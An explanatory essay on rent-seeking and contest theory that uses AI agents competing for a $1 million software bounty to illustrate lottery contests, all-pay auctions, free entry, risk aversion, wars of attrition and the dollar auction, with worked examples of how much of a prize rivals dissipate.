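# Do competing AI agents dissipate resources the way rent-seeking contestants do?

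## Rents, contests and what it means to dissipate a prize

Rent-seeking is the use of resources to capture wealth that already exists, or that someone else's decision will hand out, rather than to produce more of it. A company that lobbies for a scarce import licence is seeking a rent, and so, in economic terms, is a thief. Economists study this rivalry with models of contests, which *Experimental Research on Contests* (Chowdhury, Kovenock and Mukherjee, 2024) defines as situations in which rivals compete for a prize by spending resources that they cannot get back, whoever wins. Because the losers also spend resources, the rivals' total spending can equal much of the prize's value, and economists then say that they have dissipated the prize.

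The theory was developed to study firms, lobbyists and governments. It applies equally to AI agents (programs that choose and carry out actions to achieve a goal) when they compete by using computing power and electricity.

### A million-dollar bounty

Suppose a software company offers $1 million for the first working repair of a flaw in its code. Ten AI agents, each with a different owner, set to work. Any of them could find the repair alone, and more computing time gives an agent a better chance of finding it first. Only one owner can collect the money, and the other nine get nothing for the computing they paid for.

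The prize is the bounty, and its value, V, is $1 million. A prize is a rent when the competition moves it between rivals without creating it. The bounty comes close to that: the repair is worth having, but one agent would have delivered it, and the work of the other nine mostly settles who gets paid. An agent's outlay, x, is what its owner spends on winning, measured in the same units as the prize, so in dollars and not in chip-hours. The dissipation rate is the total outlay divided by the value of the prize:

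dissipation rate = (x₁ + x₂ + … + x₁₀) / V

If each owner spends $60,000, the rate is 60 percent.

What an agent gets for its outlay depends on the contest success function, the rule that turns everyone's outlays into chances of winning (or into shares of the prize, where the rivals can divide it). The economist Gordon Tullock proposed the best-known one in 1980. It gives agent i the chance

pᵢ = xᵢʳ / (x₁ʳ + x₂ʳ + … + xₙʳ)

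The exponent r measures decisiveness, or how surely the larger outlay wins. At r = 0 the winner is drawn at random, so spending doesn't affect the chance of winning. At r = 1 the contest is a lottery in which an agent that makes a fifth of the total outlay has a one-in-five chance of winning. As r grows without limit, the rule approaches an all-pay auction, in which the highest outlay wins for certain and everyone pays what they bid. Under any of these rules, a contestant's expected profit is its chance of winning times the prize, minus its outlay (Sheremeta 2018, *Experimental Research on Contests*).

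To predict outlays, economists look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no contestant gains by changing its own choice alone. In the lottery version of the bounty, suppose nine agents spend $90,000 each. If the tenth also spends $90,000, it has a one in ten chance of winning $1 million and an expected profit of $10,000. Raising its outlay to $120,000 increases its chance to 12.9 percent but cuts its expected profit to about $9,000. Lowering its outlay to $60,000 also cuts the profit to about $9,000. No other outlay yields a higher expected profit than $90,000, and every agent is in the same position, so $90,000 each is the equilibrium and the dissipation rate is 90 percent. If all ten spent $9 each, they would have the same chances and keep nearly the whole million between them, but any one of them could then make its victory nearly certain by spending a few thousand dollars.

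Over-dissipation means a dissipation rate above 100 percent. The overbidding rate is how far average outlay exceeds the Nash prediction, as a fraction of that prediction. Agents can overbid without over-dissipating, although Sheremeta treats the two terms as names for one phenomenon. If the ten agents spend $99,000 each on average, they overbid by 10 percent but dissipate only 99 percent of the prize.

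Over-dissipation can refer to the outcome of a single contest or to the expected outcome. In a single contest, total spending may exceed the value of the prize by chance, because several contestants who vary their spending unpredictably all happen to spend heavily. Over-dissipation in expectation is stranger, because it means contestants lose money on average by taking part. Hillman and Long (2017), in *Rent Seeking*, point out that Nash behaviour rules this out, so it requires emotion or some other departure from rational calculation.

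### Where the idea came from

When a monopolist raises its price, some customers stop buying, and the value lost with those purchases is the "deadweight loss". The remaining customers pay more, but economists in the 1950s counted the extra as a transfer to the monopolist's owners, not as a cost to society. Measured this way, monopoly seemed to do little harm, and Tullock (2003) recalled in *The Origin Rent-Seeking Concept* that two estimates put the loss at 0.07 and 0.01 percent of US national product. *The Welfare Costs of Tariffs, Monopolies, and Theft* (Tullock, 1967, reprinted in 2008) quotes Robert Mundell's 1962 warning that unless economists re-examined their tools, someone would conclude that "economics has ceased to be important".

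Tullock answered that the transfer is costly because people spend resources to obtain it. If a firm could earn a monopoly profit of $100 by spending $99 to drive its rivals out of the industry, it would do so. Its accounts would then show a profit of only $1, and a statistician looking there for the harm done by monopoly would find almost none. Tullock applied the same reasoning to theft. The stolen goods only change hands, but thieves invest in stealing and householders in stopping them.

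Anne Krueger named rent-seeking seven years later in *The Political Economy of the Rent-Seeking Society* (1974), which studied countries that capped imports and so made import licences valuable. Where officials issued licences in proportion to the size of a firm's plant, a firm with idle machinery could still profit by building more. She estimated that rents came to 7.3 percent of national income in India in 1964, and that rents from import licences alone came to about 15 percent of gross national product in Turkey in 1968. These figures measure the value of the prizes. Krueger had no direct data on what was spent to win them, but she reasoned that it would be surprising if nobody competed for such large prizes when there were ways to do so.

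In *The Social Costs of Monopoly and Regulation*, a working paper published the following year, the legal scholar Richard Posner (1974) proposed a way to estimate the waste from seeking a monopoly despite the missing data. He assumed that seeking a monopoly is itself a competitive business, so that its expected profit is zero, and that the cost of seeking does not rise as more people try. Total spending then equals the value of the monopoly, so an economist can estimate the waste from the size of the prize. In his example, ten firms have equal chances at a monopoly worth $1 million, and each spends $100,000. One makes a large profit and nine lose what they spent, but together they have spent the full $1 million. The example also suggested to Posner that the costs of monopoly had gone unnoticed because most of them come from failed attempts to obtain one, such as unsuccessful lobbying campaigns.

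Full dissipation depends mostly on the zero-profit assumption. In the lottery version of the bounty, ten agents spending $100,000 each would not be in equilibrium, because any one of them would do better by cutting its spending to about $49,000. Posner defended the assumption by appealing to free entry. Anyone can apply for a patent or a television licence, so newcomers will keep arriving while there is profit to be made. That is plausible for some prizes, but much less so for a contest that only a few firms can afford to join. Tullock came to doubt that rivals usually spend the whole rent because, as Hillman and Long report, he saw far less rent-seeking than the size of the available rents would suggest.

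### What counts as waste

Rent-seeking makes society poorer because people use up real resources to capture a transfer, as Tollison (2012) explains in *The economic theory of rent seeking*. But only part of what an owner spends on the bounty may be used up. Electricity is used up, while a fee to an auctioneer or to the company that runs the bounty only transfers money. Chips keep some of their value because the owner can resell them or use them for other work. Suppose that each of the ten owners pays $100,000, made up as follows.

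| Payment | Owner pays | Owner loses for good | Society loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | $40,000 | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Fee to the sponsor for an early look at the code | $25,000 | $25,000 | $0 |
| Chips, resold afterwards for $30,000 | $35,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Total | $100,000 | $70,000 | $45,000 |

Together, the ten owners have paid out $1 million, which looks like full dissipation. But they cannot recover $700,000 of it, and only this amount is outlay in the strict sense, which gives a dissipation rate of 70 percent. The resources destroyed are worth $450,000. A reported figure for what rivals "spend" could refer to any of these three amounts.

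Waste is clearest when the effort leaves nothing behind. According to Econlib's *Anne O. Krueger*, Turkish exporters shipped stones and dumped them overboard to collect export subsidies. Transfers are harder to judge. Posner favoured auctioning television licences partly because an auction would replace the real cost of rival applicants' legal hearings with a payment to the public. But a transfer can itself become a prize. Posner and Krueger both observed that bribes enrich officials and also lead other people to spend effort on becoming officials. Krueger described candidates who acquired extra education and stayed unemployed while they waited for a post.

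Part of what contestants pay for inputs can also be a transfer. When inputs are scarce, competition among contestants bids up their price, and some of the payment becomes profit for the suppliers. Posner noted that the cost to society is then smaller than the cost to the contestants. If ten owners bid up the price of the same chips, the extra money they pay is a transfer to the chipmaker and uses up no resources.

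Spending on durable assets can still be wasteful. Krueger's firms built factories to win licences, but the industry already had idle machinery, so the extra plant produced nothing that anyone needed. A chip bought for a contest keeps its value only if somebody has a use for it afterwards, and if all ten owners sell at once, the resale price may be lower than they expected.

Contests can also produce something useful. When American regulators kept air fares above cost, airlines competed by improving service until their returns fell to a normal level. Passengers benefited, but Posner argued that the improvements were worth less to them than they cost, because airlines would have offered worthwhile improvements without fixed fares. Research is a more favourable case, because the prospect of a patent attracts resources that society wants spent on research if the market alone would produce too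 few inventions. This is the usual economic justification for patents.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. It is one of the problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute set prizes in 2000, according to the institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026). A computer has checked every step of the proof. AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic but withholds $1 million* (2026) reports that the institute will nevertheless hold back the $1 million prize until mathematicians understand and broadly accept the argument. The proof is valuable whether or not anyone is ever paid for it. Spending on such a race is wasteful only to the extent that rivals duplicate one another's work or spend more to finish sooner, and even a losing team may have learned something.

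### Contests and their neighbours

Several familiar problems resemble contests but work differently. When too many boats fish the same lake, for example, each boat's catch leaves fewer fish for the others and for next year, so the competition depletes the stock they are competing for. The $1 million bounty, by contrast, stays the same however much computing the agents use, and the waste is in the effort they put into winning it.

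Ordinary price competition is less wasteful. If ten agents offer to translate a manual and undercut one another, the rent shrinks and the customer keeps the difference. The agents that lose the job have spent little beyond the effort of quoting a price. Hillman and Long base the contrast on entry. Competitors who can enter a monopolist's market bid its profits away, while competitors who cannot enter fight over who will be the monopolist. The airlines with their fixed fares were somewhere in between. The regulator limited both entry and price competition, so the airlines already in the market competed for passengers through better service, which raised their costs.

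A contest resembles a prisoner's dilemma in that all the contestants would be better off if they all held back, but the comparison is misleading. In the dilemma, two suspects questioned separately each get a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, so both confess and both do worse than if they had kept silent. In a contest, the best outlay depends on what the rival spends. With two agents and a lottery for $1 million, Hillman and Long's formula gives a best reply of $160,000 against a rival that spends $40,000, $250,000 against one that spends $250,000, and $160,000 against one that spends $640,000. Against a rival that spends $1 million or more, the best reply is to stay out. Heavy spending can therefore lead a rival to spend more or deter it, and such deterrence is impossible in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma.

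So being good at pursuing their goals is not enough to make contestants escalate. An optimizer here means any system that picks actions by how well they serve an objective, such as a trained AI agent, a trading algorithm or a profit-seeking firm. When would optimizers competing for a prize keep raising their spending until most of the prize's value is gone, and what would dampen that spending?

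## Contests decided partly by luck

Suppose each hour of computing gives an agent one more random try at the repair, and every try is equally likely to work. The agents are then in a lottery contest, with r = 1 in Tullock's formula. The miners who maintain the digital currency Bitcoin compete this way to add the next block of transactions and collect a reward, because each miner's chance of winning is proportional to the computing it does. *Best-Response Dynamics in Tullock Contests with Convex Costs* (Ghosh, 2023) treats the Tullock contest as an exact model of the game among miners who are indifferent to risk.

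The formula assumes that when one contestant withdraws, its chances pass to the others in proportion to the chances they already had. In the survey *The theory of contests*, Corchón considers this debatable and gives the example of a sports league in which one team's absence changes the relative chances of the other two. Copies of one AI model might also break the assumption. If two copies tend to try the same repairs in the same order, one copy's withdrawal mostly helps the other.

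### Where the spending stops

In a lottery contest, each dollar spent is like a raffle ticket. If the agents hold T tickets in total, one more has about a 1/T chance of winning the prize, worth V, so it wins V/T on average. But it also lowers the chances of all the existing tickets, including the buyer's own. An agent with a share p of the tickets therefore gains only (1 − p)V/T from buying another. It stops buying when this gain falls to the $1 price, which happens when T = (1 − p)V.

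With n identical agents, each holds a share of 1/n, and total outlay is (n − 1)V/n. Two agents together spend half of the prize's value, because half of a new ticket's chance of winning comes at the expense of the buyer's other tickets. With ten agents, only a tenth does, and together they spend 90 percent of the prize's value.

Other values of r need some calculus. Let S be the sum of xⱼʳ over an agent's rivals. If the agent spends x, its expected profit is

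V · xʳ / (xʳ + S) − x

The best outlay is the one at which another dollar adds exactly a dollar of expected prize. Setting the derivative to zero gives

V · r · xʳ⁻¹ · S / (xʳ + S)² = 1

In a symmetric equilibrium everyone spends the same x, so S = (n − 1)xʳ and xʳ + S = nxʳ. Substituting these into the condition leaves r(n − 1)V / (n²x) = 1, and so

x = r(n − 1)V / n²

Together, the n agents spend r(n − 1)V/n, so the dissipation rate is r(n − 1)/n. The table applies the formulas to the $1 million bounty.

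| Agents | Outlay each (r = 1) | Total outlay (r = 1) | Expected profit each (r = 1) | Total outlay (r = ½) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $250,000 | $500,000 | $250,000 | $250,000 |
| 3 | $222,222 | $666,667 | $111,111 | $333,333 |
| 10 | $90,000 | $900,000 | $10,000 | $450,000 |

Each newcomer leads the others to spend a little less, but total outlay still rises. The dissipation rate depends on the number of independent decision-makers. If two owners each run five agents and direct them towards the owner's profit, the contest has two contestants and a dissipation rate of 50 percent. If each of the ten agents tried to win for itself, the rate would be 90 percent.

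These results contradict the assumption that rivals spend the whole rent. In *Efficient Rent Seeking*, Tullock notes that most of the other papers in the 1980 collection where it appeared make this assumption, which he calls "not necessarily true" because average and marginal cost can differ. In the contest between two agents, each dollar spent wins $2 of the prize on average, but an extra dollar would raise the spender's expected winnings by only $1, so neither agent gains by spending more.

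Spending can rise with each reply and then level off. If one of two agents spends $40,000, the other's best reply is $160,000. The first agent's best reply is then $240,000, and the second's is about $249,900. After that, neither gains much by changing its spending. Ghosh proved that identical contestants who take turns choosing their best replies always approach the equilibrium quickly, provided that each extra unit of effort costs at least as much as the one before. In experiments, people usually spend more than the equilibrium amount, as Chowdhury and Marini (2023) note in *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments*.

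### The limit on decisiveness

The formula fails when r is high enough that an agent would do better to spend nothing. It predicts that spending rises in proportion to r without limit, so with two agents and r = 3, each would spend $750,000 and the dissipation rate would be 150 percent. But each would then have an even chance at $1 million, for an expected loss of $250,000, when it could stay out and lose nothing. Spending $750,000 is better than spending slightly more or less, but worse than spending zero. *The solution to the Tullock rent-seeking game when R > 2* (Baye, Kovenock and de Vries, 1994) describes the result as a false appearance of over-dissipation.

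In the symmetric equilibrium, each agent expects a profit of V/n − x, which equals V[n − r(n − 1)]/n². This is negative when r exceeds n/(n − 1), a limit of 2 for two agents, 1.5 for three and about 1.11 for ten. At the limit, the agents together spend the whole prize. Up to that point, the contest has a pure equilibrium, meaning that each agent chooses a definite amount, and in it all n agents take part and spend equally.

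The limit falls as the number of rivals grows because a decisive contest is unprofitable for anyone with a small chance of winning. *The Complexity of Tullock Contests* (2024) shows that a contestant who takes part must have at least a (r − 1)/r chance of winning. If r = 1.8, the minimum is 44 percent, so at most two can take part. With three agents, there could then be an equilibrium in which two spend $450,000 each and the third stays out.

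When r exceeds 2, there is no pure-strategy equilibrium, and contestants must randomize their outlays. Baye and colleagues proved that two such contestants do not over-dissipate on average, meaning that their expected total outlay does not exceed the prize. Each can guarantee itself at least zero profit by spending nothing, so their combined expected profit, which is the prize minus their expected total outlay, cannot be negative.

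### Cheaper computing and rising costs

Suppose an hour of computing costs c dollars. Corchón's version of the formula shows that each agent buys r(n − 1)V/(n²c) hours. Multiplying by c gives the agent's total spending, which therefore does not depend on the price. At $2 an hour, each of ten agents in the lottery contest buys 45,000 hours. At $1 an hour, each buys 90,000 hours and still spends $90,000. If one agent kept to 45,000 hours while its rivals doubled theirs, its chance of winning would fall from 10 percent to about 5 percent.

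So cheaper computing doesn't save the contestants any money. Its effect on electricity use depends on why the price fell. If the same chips become cheaper to rent, electricity use doubles along with the computing hours. If new chips do the same work with half the electricity, total use doesn't change.

*Search Contests* (2026) finds the same effect of price in a different model. Each contestant pays for random draws of varying quality until it finds one good enough to submit, and the best submission wins. With ten contestants and a $1 million prize, each makes 100,000 draws on average if a draw costs $1, and 200,000 if it costs 50 cents. Total expected spending is $1 million in both cases, more than in a lottery contest with the same number of contestants.

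Costs restrain spending when each additional unit is dearer than the last. An agent might use its owner's idle chips first, then rent ordinary ones, then pay a premium for immediate access. Suppose that x units of effort cost xᵏ dollars, with k greater than 1. The last unit then costs k times as much as the average unit. Because an agent stops when the last unit is no longer worth its cost, it stops while its total bill is still low, and the dissipation rate becomes

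r(n − 1) / (nk)

For r = 1 and k = 2, the dissipation rate is 25 percent with two agents, 33 percent with three and 45 percent with ten. More generally, Dickson, MacKenzie and Sekeris (2020), in *Rent dissipation in share contests*, divide the rate by the elasticity of cost, the percentage by which cost rises when effort rises by 1 percent. *How Wasteful is Signaling?* (2026) points out that a lottery contest with costs of xᵏ is equivalent to one with ordinary costs and r = 1/k. However many agents join, together they never spend more than 1/k of the prize.

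This restraint works only if each purchase an agent makes raises the price of its next one. A shortage that raises the market price equally for everyone only increases c, so the agents buy fewer hours but spend the same total amount of money.

### Unequal rivals

A prize may be worth more to one contestant than to another. In a lottery contest, each contestant who takes part stops at the point where total outlay, T, equals (1 − p) times its own valuation. For two contestants with valuations v₁ and v₂, this gives p₁ = 1 − T/v₁ and p₂ = 1 − T/v₂. The two chances add up to 1, so

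T = v₁v₂ / (v₁ + v₂)

If the prize is worth $100 to both contestants, they spend $50 in total. If it is worth $100 to one and $25 to the other, they spend only $20. The favourite spends $16, the underdog spends $4, and the favourite wins four times in five.

Both contestants contribute to the decline. Suppose each starts by spending $25, the equilibrium for equal rivals, and the prize then becomes worth three-quarters less to one of them, the underdog. If the favourite keeps spending $25, the underdog does best to spend nothing. But with no active rival, the favourite could win with a token amount, so it cuts back. The underdog then finds it worthwhile to return, and they settle at $16 for the favourite and $4 for the underdog. At that point the favourite holds four-fifths of the tickets, so if it bought another, four-fifths of that ticket's chance of winning would come at the expense of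 tickets it already held.

Nti (1999), in *Rent-Seeking with Asymmetric Valuations*, found that the effects of a higher valuation depend on whether it belongs to the favourite or the underdog. When the favourite values the prize at $100 and the underdog values it at $25, they spend $20 in total. If the underdog's valuation rises to $50, both spend more and the total rises to $33. If the favourite's valuation rises to $400 instead, the favourite spends more but the underdog spends less, and the total rises to only $23.50. Total spending can never exceed the underdog's valuation.

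A favourite may even prefer the contest to a free coin toss. In the $100 and $25 example, it expects a profit of $64 from the contest and $50 from the coin toss. Corchón calculates that the favourite prefers the contest whenever its valuation is more than about 2.4 times its rival's.

Lower spending isn't always an improvement, because the prize may go to the contestant who values it less. *Rent dissipation and efficiency in a contest with asymmetric valuations* (1998) therefore measures efficiency as the share of the greatest possible benefit that the contest captures. Suppose one contestant values the prize at $100 while the other's valuation falls from $100 to $73. Total spending drops from $50 to $42, but the expected benefit after subtracting spending also drops, from $50 to $46, because the contestant who values the prize less still wins 42 percent of the time.

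Unequal costs reduce spending too. Suppose two agents compete for the $1 million bounty and one pays four times as much as the other for the same computing. The equilibrium formula in Díaz-García, Paarporn and Marden's *Incentive Design in Competitive Resource Allocation* (2026) gives spending of $160,000 each, or $320,000 in total, compared with $500,000 if their costs were equal. The agent with cheaper computing gets four times as much of it and wins 80 percent of the time. Total spending falls further if only this agent's price drops, but stays the same if both agents' prices drop by the same percentage.

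With three or more contestants, the weakest may drop out. Two owners who each value a repair at $1 million together spend $500,000. A third owner gains from spending its first dollar only if it values the repair at more than $500,000, and otherwise spends nothing. At least two contestants are always active, as Thach, Chan and colleagues (2026) observe in *Guiding Worker Self-Selection in Crowdsourcing Contests*.

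A newcomer who takes part raises total spending but may lead some rivals to spend more and others less, according to *Rent-seeking with asymmetric valuations* (2006). If a second underdog who values the prize at $25 joins the $100 and $25 contest, the favourite increases its outlay from $16 to about $17.30, while the original underdog cuts its own from $4 to about $2.50.

### Free entry

These examples all had a fixed number of potential contestants. But if the bounty leaves each of two agents with an expected profit of $250,000, other owners will want to join. Suppose that entering costs each owner F dollars, perhaps for staff time to set up an agent, before any spending on the contest. In a lottery contest with n equal agents, each expects a profit of V/n² before subtracting the entry cost. Owners keep entering until one more entrant would push this profit below F, so the number of entrants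 is √(V/F), rounded down.

| Cost of entry | Agents that enter | Total outlay in the contest | Total cost of entry | Combined cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $250,000 | 2 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $1,000,000 |
| $40,000 | 5 | $800,000 | $200,000 | $1,000,000 |
| $10,000 | 10 | $900,000 | $100,000 | $1,000,000 |

Posner's claim that rivals spend the full value of the prize is therefore right when anyone can enter and the cost of entering counts as spending. A high entry cost keeps rivals out and reduces spending within the contest, but the entrants spend the difference on entering. The entry cost is also a loss to society if it pays for staff time, but not if it is a fee to the sponsor.

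Making the contest less decisive doesn't help either once the number of agents can adjust. With r = ½, ten agents would spend only $450,000 on the bounty, but the profits would attract more. If entry cost $10,000, fifty agents would enter, spending $490,000 in the contest and $500,000 on entry. Higgins, Shughart and Tollison also let the number of participants adjust in *Free entry and efficient rent seeking*, and Baye and colleagues report that rivals in such models dissipate almost the whole rent.

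The cost of entry includes what an entrant could have earned doing something else. Corchón models entry as a choice between the contest and productive work, and finds that more contestants enter when productive work pays less. An owner whose chips would otherwise sit idle gives up very little by entering. If entry costs each agent only $100, including what its owner gives up, a hundred agents compete for the million dollars and together spend 99 percent of it in the contest.

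Mistaken beliefs can push spending even higher. *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests* (Santos-Pinto and Sekeris, 2025) examines contestants who overestimate what their effort achieves. More overconfidence always brings more entrants and can lead to over-dissipation. But when overconfidence is already high relative to the number of contestants, a further increase makes them spend less.

Nearly complete dissipation is also possible with few contestants if they move one after another and can see what earlier ones have spent. *Optimal Sequential Contests* (2018) offers this as a reason why rents might disappear without an unrealistically large number of contestants. An early mover gains by spending heavily because later movers respond by spending less. In a lottery contest, moving in sequence rather than simultaneously makes no difference with two agents, but it raises the dissipation rate from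 67 to 79 percent with three and from 75 to 91 percent with four.

### Caution and tight budgets

The calculations so far assume that owners care only about average profit. In a winner-take-all contest, owners must cover their spending whether or not they win, so those who dislike risk usually spend less. *Rentseeking by Players with Constant Absolute Risk Aversion* (Cornes and Hartley, 2000) studies contestants whose attitude to a given gamble doesn't depend on their wealth. Suppose two such owners would each accept about $280,000 in place of an even chance at $1 million. In the lottery contest, each would spend about $190,000 instead of $250,000, and the dissipation rate would fall from 50 to 38 percent.

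When rivals divide the prize, the dissipation rate also depends on the prize's size. Dickson and colleagues consider contestants for whom each extra dollar of prize is worth less than the last. If the worth of a share grows with its square root, contestants spend only twice as much on a prize four times as large, so the dissipation rate halves. For a small enough prize, total spending can exceed the prize's money value even in equilibrium. The contestants still don't lose by their own valuation, because the first few dollars of prize are worth more to them than the money they spend.

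A budget limit has no effect if it is above the equilibrium outlay, which is $250,000 per agent in the two-agent bounty. If neither owner can spend more than $40,000, both spend exactly that much and total outlay falls to $80,000. If only one of them faces the limit, the other's best reply is to spend $160,000, and the total is $200,000. The richer owner could still afford $250,000, but raising its outlay from $160,000 to $250,000 against a rival spending $40,000 would increase its chance of winning by only about six percentage points.

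## Contests won by the highest spender

In an all-pay auction, the highest spender always wins, whereas in a lottery contest a lower spender still has a chance. Suppose the software company now pays its $1 million for the best repair it receives by Friday, and more computing always produces a better repair. If two agents have spent the same amount, whichever one spends another dollar on computing wins the $1 million.

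### Why no single bid is stable

If one agent spends $400,000, its rival's best reply is $400,001, which wins for certain and leaves a profit of almost $600,000. The first agent would then want to spend $400,002, and so on until spending approaches $1 million. At that point the agent that is behind does better to spend nothing. Once it drops out, the other agent can win with a single dollar, so it cuts its spending and becomes cheap to outspend again. The best replies repeat this cycle instead of converging as they do in the lottery contest.

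Hillman and Samet (1987) show in *Dissipation of contestable rents by small numbers of contenders* that there is no equilibrium in which every agent spends a definite amount. An agent that spends money and loses would rather have spent nothing, and a lone spender would rather have spent less. Agents that tie for the lead would each rather spend slightly more or, if their outlays are already close to the $1 million prize, drop out. If nobody spends anything, any agent could win by spending one dollar.

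An agent can avoid this trap only if its rival cannot predict what it will spend, so in equilibrium both choose their outlays at random. Let F(x) be the probability that the rival spends less than x. An agent that spends x then has an expected profit of F(x)V − x. It will randomize only among amounts that are equally profitable, since otherwise it would stop using the worse ones. An outlay close to zero costs almost nothing and almost never wins, so its expected profit is zero. The same must therefore be true of every other outlay the agent uses:

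F(x)V − x = 0, which gives F(x) = x/V

The rival is equally likely to spend any amount between zero and $1 million. Spending $300,000 therefore wins the $1 million prize 30 percent of the time, which breaks even on average. Each agent spends an average of $500,000, so their expected total is $1 million and neither expects a profit. In the lottery contest, the same two agents would spend half as much.

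Adding rivals doesn't change the expected total. With ten agents, each spends $100,000 on average but less than $2,000 half the time. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1996) found in *The all-pay auction with complete information* that three or more equal rivals have infinitely many other equilibria, in which some of them stay out all or part of the time. The expected total in all of these is still V, the value of the prize. Posner's conclusion that rivals spend the full value of the prize depends on free entry, but two equal rivals in an all-pay auction spend that much on average without it.

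The same spread of spending can arise even if no agent chooses its amount at random, as long as each agent's budget determines how much it spends and its rivals don't know that budget.

Hillman and Samet identify risk aversion and a minimum outlay as two conditions that reduce total spending. The cautious owners from the lottery contest would each accept about $280,000 in place of an even chance at $1 million. Together they spend an average of about 69 percent of the prize in the all-pay auction, compared with 38 percent in the lottery. A minimum outlay has a smaller effect. If neither agent can take part for less than $100,000, they together spend $990,000 on average, and in one contest in a hundred both stay out and nobody collects the prize.

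### Expected and realized over-dissipation

Although the two agents together spend $1 million on average, their total can be anything from zero to $2 million, and it exceeds $1 million in half of all contests. The average total is about $1.33 million in those contests and $667,000 in the others. Baye, Kovenock and De Vries (1999), in *The incidence of overdissipation in rent-seeking contests*, calculated that the share of contests with over-dissipation falls from 50 percent with two equal contestants to 44 percent as their number grows without limit.

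No single agent ever spends more than the prize is worth. With two agents, the winner spends $667,000 on average and makes a profit of $333,000, while the loser loses $333,000. Over-dissipation happens when both bids are high.

If total spending averages more than the value of the prize over many contests, as it sometimes does in laboratory experiments, that is evidence of mistakes. A single contest in which two agents together spend $1.3 million competing for a $1 million prize is not evidence that either made one.

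### When one rival has an advantage

Now suppose the prize is worth $100 to the favourite and $25 to the underdog. The underdog will never bid more than $25, so the favourite can win for certain by bidding a cent more, for a profit of about $75. Every bid it uses must therefore have an expected profit of $75. If G(x) is the probability that the underdog bids less than x, this means that

100 · G(x) − x = 75, which gives G(x) = (75 + x)/100

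The underdog stays out three times in four. Otherwise it is equally likely to bid any amount up to $25, so its average bid is about $3.10, counting the times it stays out as zero. To leave the underdog with no profitable bid, the favourite always bids, with any amount between zero and $25 equally likely, for an average of $12.50. Together they spend about $15.60 on average, and the favourite wins seven times in eight.

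If the favourite values the prize at v₁ and the underdog values it at v₂, their expected total spending is v₂(v₁ + v₂)/(2v₁). The table compares this with total spending in a lottery contest when the favourite values the prize at $100.

| Underdog's valuation | Total in an all-pay auction | Total in a lottery contest |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | $100.00 | $50.00 |
| $90 | $85.50 | $47.40 |
| $50 | $37.50 | $33.30 |
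| $25 | $15.60 | $20.00 |

Expected spending is higher in the all-pay auction than in the lottery only if the underdog's valuation is above about 41 percent of the favourite's. Near-equals spend so much in the all-pay auction because neither has a safe way to profit. The favourite's guaranteed profit is the gap between the two valuations. As the gap closes, the underdog enters more often and bids higher, and the favourite has to match it. Starting from equality, a $1 drop in one contestant's valuation reduces expected spending by about $1.50 in the all-pay auction but by only 25 cents in the lottery, where the weaker contestant can still win by luck.

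Differences in cost work the same way, because an agent that pays twice as much for computing behaves like one that values the prize half as much. If two agents both value the bounty at $1 million, the dissipation rate equals the lower cost divided by the higher. The rate is 91 percent if one agent pays 10 percent more for the same computing, and 25 percent if it pays four times as much. Copies of one model that rent the same chips would have similar costs, so their dissipation rate would be near the top of this range.

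When all the valuations differ, only the two contestants with the highest valuations take part, and the others are deterred. Hillman and Riley (1989), in *Politically Contestable Rents and Transfers*, use this to explain why few groups lobby for political favours and why they spend little compared with what the favours are worth. Their explanation is one answer to Tullock's puzzle of why he saw so little rent-seeking.

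Adding underdogs can even reduce total spending. If a second contestant also values the prize at $25, the expected total is still $15.60 when one underdog stays out, but about $15.20 when both take part equally often.

### Wars of attrition

In an all-pay auction, contestants commit their money before they learn what their rivals have bid. In a war of attrition, they spend as they go, and the prize goes to whoever gives up last. The winner stops paying when the loser quits, so the amount it pays depends on how long the loser persists, not on how long the winner was prepared to continue.

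Suppose two agents claim the same internet address, worth $1 million to each, and each spends $1,000 an hour on its claim until one withdraws. Another hour is worth paying for if the rival has at least a one in a thousand chance of withdrawing during it. In the symmetric equilibrium, each agent withdraws with about that probability every hour, however long the dispute has lasted. On average the dispute lasts 500 hours and costs the two agents $1 million in total, equal to the value of the address, as in the all-pay auction.

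The range of outcomes is wider, however. Total spending exceeds $1 million in about 37 percent of disputes, and in about 14 percent even the winner spends more than the address is worth. In other equilibria, one agent is convinced that the other will never give up, so it should withdraw at once, and the winner gets the address for almost nothing.

### The dollar auction

The best-known example of runaway spending is a party game that Martin Shubik described in *The Dollar Auction game* (1971). An auctioneer sells a dollar bill to the highest bidder, but the losing bidder must also pay its bid. Conversable Economist's *Martin Shubik's Dollar Auction Game* (2011) gives an example in which player A has bid 95 cents and player B has bid $1. If A quits, it loses 95 cents, but if it bids $1.05 and wins, it loses only 5 cents. B then reasons the same way, so it seems that neither can ever stop.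 Shubik advised playing the game with a large crowd in high spirits, before people start to calculate.

The error is to assume that the next bid will win. A must pay its 95 cents whatever it does, so it is only choosing whether to pay another 10 cents for a chance at the dollar. That bid breaks even on average if B then quits one time in ten. The calculation is the same whether the bidding has reached 20 cents or $2, so past spending is not a reason to continue or stop.

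*Multilateral Deescalation in the Dollar Auction* (Ødegaard and Zheng, 2017) derives equilibria for the game with 5-cent steps and no limit on budgets. In a duel between two players, the lower bidder raises its bid with a probability of 90 percent and otherwise quits. Entering a duel has an expected profit of zero, so after the opening bid of 5 cents, a second player does equally well by staying out. If it always stays out, the dollar sells for 5 cents. With two players, the second can also enter with any probability up to 95 percent, and the auctioneer's expected revenue ranges from 5 cents to $1 depending on that probability.

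Ødegaard and Zheng proved that equilibrium bidding in the dollar auction cannot bring in more than a dollar on average, since any player can avoid a loss by not bidding. Shubik had conjectured that it would. Individual auctions can still bring in far more than a dollar. At the most competitive extreme, the two players together pay more than $1 in about 37 percent of auctions, and the winning bid alone exceeds $1 in about 13 percent.

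Ødegaard and Zheng suggest that the escalation people observe may come from players failing to coordinate on one of the many equilibria, and need not be psychological. If each player expects the other to give way, both can bid sensibly given that expectation and still lose money on average. But if the auctioneer regularly collects more than a dollar, the players' expectations about each other cannot all be correct.

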